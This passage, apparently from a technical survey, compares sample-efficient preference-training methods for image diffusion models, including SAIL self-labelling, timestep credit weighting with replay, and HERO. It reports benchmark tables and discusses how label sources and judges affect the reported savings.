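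The ranking comes from the reward difference implied by DPO. A diffusion model cannot easily compute the probability of an image, so SAIL adds noise to the image and measures how well the model predicts that noise. An image gets a high implied reward if the preference-trained model predicts the noise more accurately than the original model does. SAIL averages over ten random draws to make the estimate steadier.

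He and colleagues compare SAIL with DiffusionDPO, which used the full dataset. Four automatic scorers judged images for 500 validation prompts, and higher is better in every column. For Stable Diffusion v1.5, the results were:

| Training | Human comparisons | PickScore | ImageReward | Aesthetic | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.62 | −0.013 | 5.38 | 26.21 |
| DiffusionDPO | about 850,000 | 21.07 | 0.206 | 5.48 | 26.57 |
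| SAIL, human labels only | 50,000 | 20.80 | 0.072 | 5.42 | 26.38 |
| SAIL, after three rounds | 50,000 | 21.00 | 0.233 | 5.49 | 26.75 |

With 6% of the labels, SAIL scores higher on three scorers. It scores slightly lower on PickScore, which comes from the same project as the human comparisons, and the same is true for the larger model SDXL. About two-thirds of the improvement in ImageReward came from the rounds without new human labels.

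Self-labelling adds no information about what people want, but it can extend what the model has learned to new prompts and images. ADPO's pseudo-labels work similarly and carry the same risk of reinforcing mistakes. When He and colleagues left human comparisons out of the second round, all three scorers they reported gave lower scores than when the comparisons were included. They also observed that images from different starting noise became alike while the model's own ratings rose.

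The comparison with DiffusionDPO makes the saving look larger than it is, because only SAIL had the extra rounds. In another experiment, the team applied two such rounds to the model trained on the full dataset. Its ImageReward rose from 0.206 to 0.430, and its PickScore from 21.07 to 21.27. The model trained on 50,000 human labels reached only 0.173 and 20.95 after two rounds. The comparison is imperfect because the prompts for the extra rounds came from a different collection, but it suggests that the other 800,000 labels still help when both models train on their own images.

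### Getting more from each score

A learner can also save queries by making better use of each score. *Selective Timestep Weighting and Advantage-Based Replay for Sample-Efficient Diffusion RLHF* (Zhu, Shrivastava and Mukhopadhyay, 2026) reports up to a sixfold saving in queries. It builds on methods such as DDPO, which trains a diffusion model directly from the scores with REINFORCE-style updates. DDPO gives every noise-removal step equal credit for the final score, although some steps affect the image much more than others.

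To divide the credit, Zhu and colleagues consider how much each step changes the expected final reward. These changes add up to the difference between the final reward and what the model expected at the start. Suppose they are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviation σₜ at step t. Given the total, the expected share of step t is then

σₜ² / (sum of all the squared standard deviations).

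If two steps have standard deviations of 3 and 1, the first gets 90% of the credit and the second 10%. Measuring σₜ during training would require many extra scores, so the method uses the squared change in the image at each step instead. It also stores recent samples and trains again on those whose scores were furthest from average, so one score can contribute to several updates. SEIKO gets a similar benefit by fitting its reward model to all past scores.

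The workshop version of *Selective Timestep Weighting* describes tests on Stable Diffusion v1.5 with five automatic reward functions. After 4,000 queries, the results for animals outside the training prompts included:

| Reward function | Untrained | DDPO | DDPO with both changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic score | 5.44 | 5.48 | 5.66 |
| ImageReward | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| HPSv2 | 0.284 | 0.289 | 0.300 |

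Each change helped on its own, and combining them worked best. DDPO had barely improved by this point, so using fewer queries than DDPO does not show that the new method needs close to the fewest possible. Both methods also used the same settings, which isolates the effect of the two changes, but DDPO might have learned faster with settings tuned for it.

This saving comes from better optimization, not from choosing informative queries.

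### Who labels and who judges

Each of the four savings is measured against a different baseline, so their sizes can't be used to rank the methods. The experiments also differ in where the labels came from and who judged the results.

| Method | Labels or scores from | Judge of the result | Reported saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information-directed exploration | Simulator based on Gemini 1.5 Pro | The same simulator | More than 10-fold |
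| HERO | People | People | More than 4-fold, on hands |
| SAIL | People, then the model itself | Automatic scorers | About 17-fold |
| Timestep weighting and replay | Automatic reward functions | The same functions | 2- to 6-fold |

A simulator makes a large experiment practical and ensures that the same rater judges every method. Asghari and colleagues chose one much larger than the 9-billion-parameter learner so that its preferences would be too complex for the learner to copy easily. This makes the learning problem more realistic, but the simulator's preferences can still be wrong. If it overrates confident answers, an efficient learner will pick up that flaw from fewer labels too, and its win rate will rise as a result. Having people or an unrelated reward model judge the trained models would show how much of the gain carries over to other raters.

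Simulated choices are also simpler than human ones. They follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly and come from a single reward function, so they leave out the disagreements between annotators that Aiyer and Shao study. This difference may especially affect the exploration rule, which selects pairs on which the reward estimates differ. Real annotators may also disagree on some of those pairs, in which case a single label would partly reflect which annotator received the pair.

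HERO avoids this problem by learning from one person at a time. In the mountain task, one evaluator preferred green scenery and another preferred snow, and each got a model that reflected their taste. When the aim is to please one person, that person's approval is a reasonable measure of success. For the four smaller tasks, each evaluator also judged all the methods in their run, so a strict or lenient evaluator affected every method alike. In the comparison on hands, the same evaluator didn't judge both methods, because D3PO's 33.3% comes from its original paper, and different people may disagree about which hands look normal.
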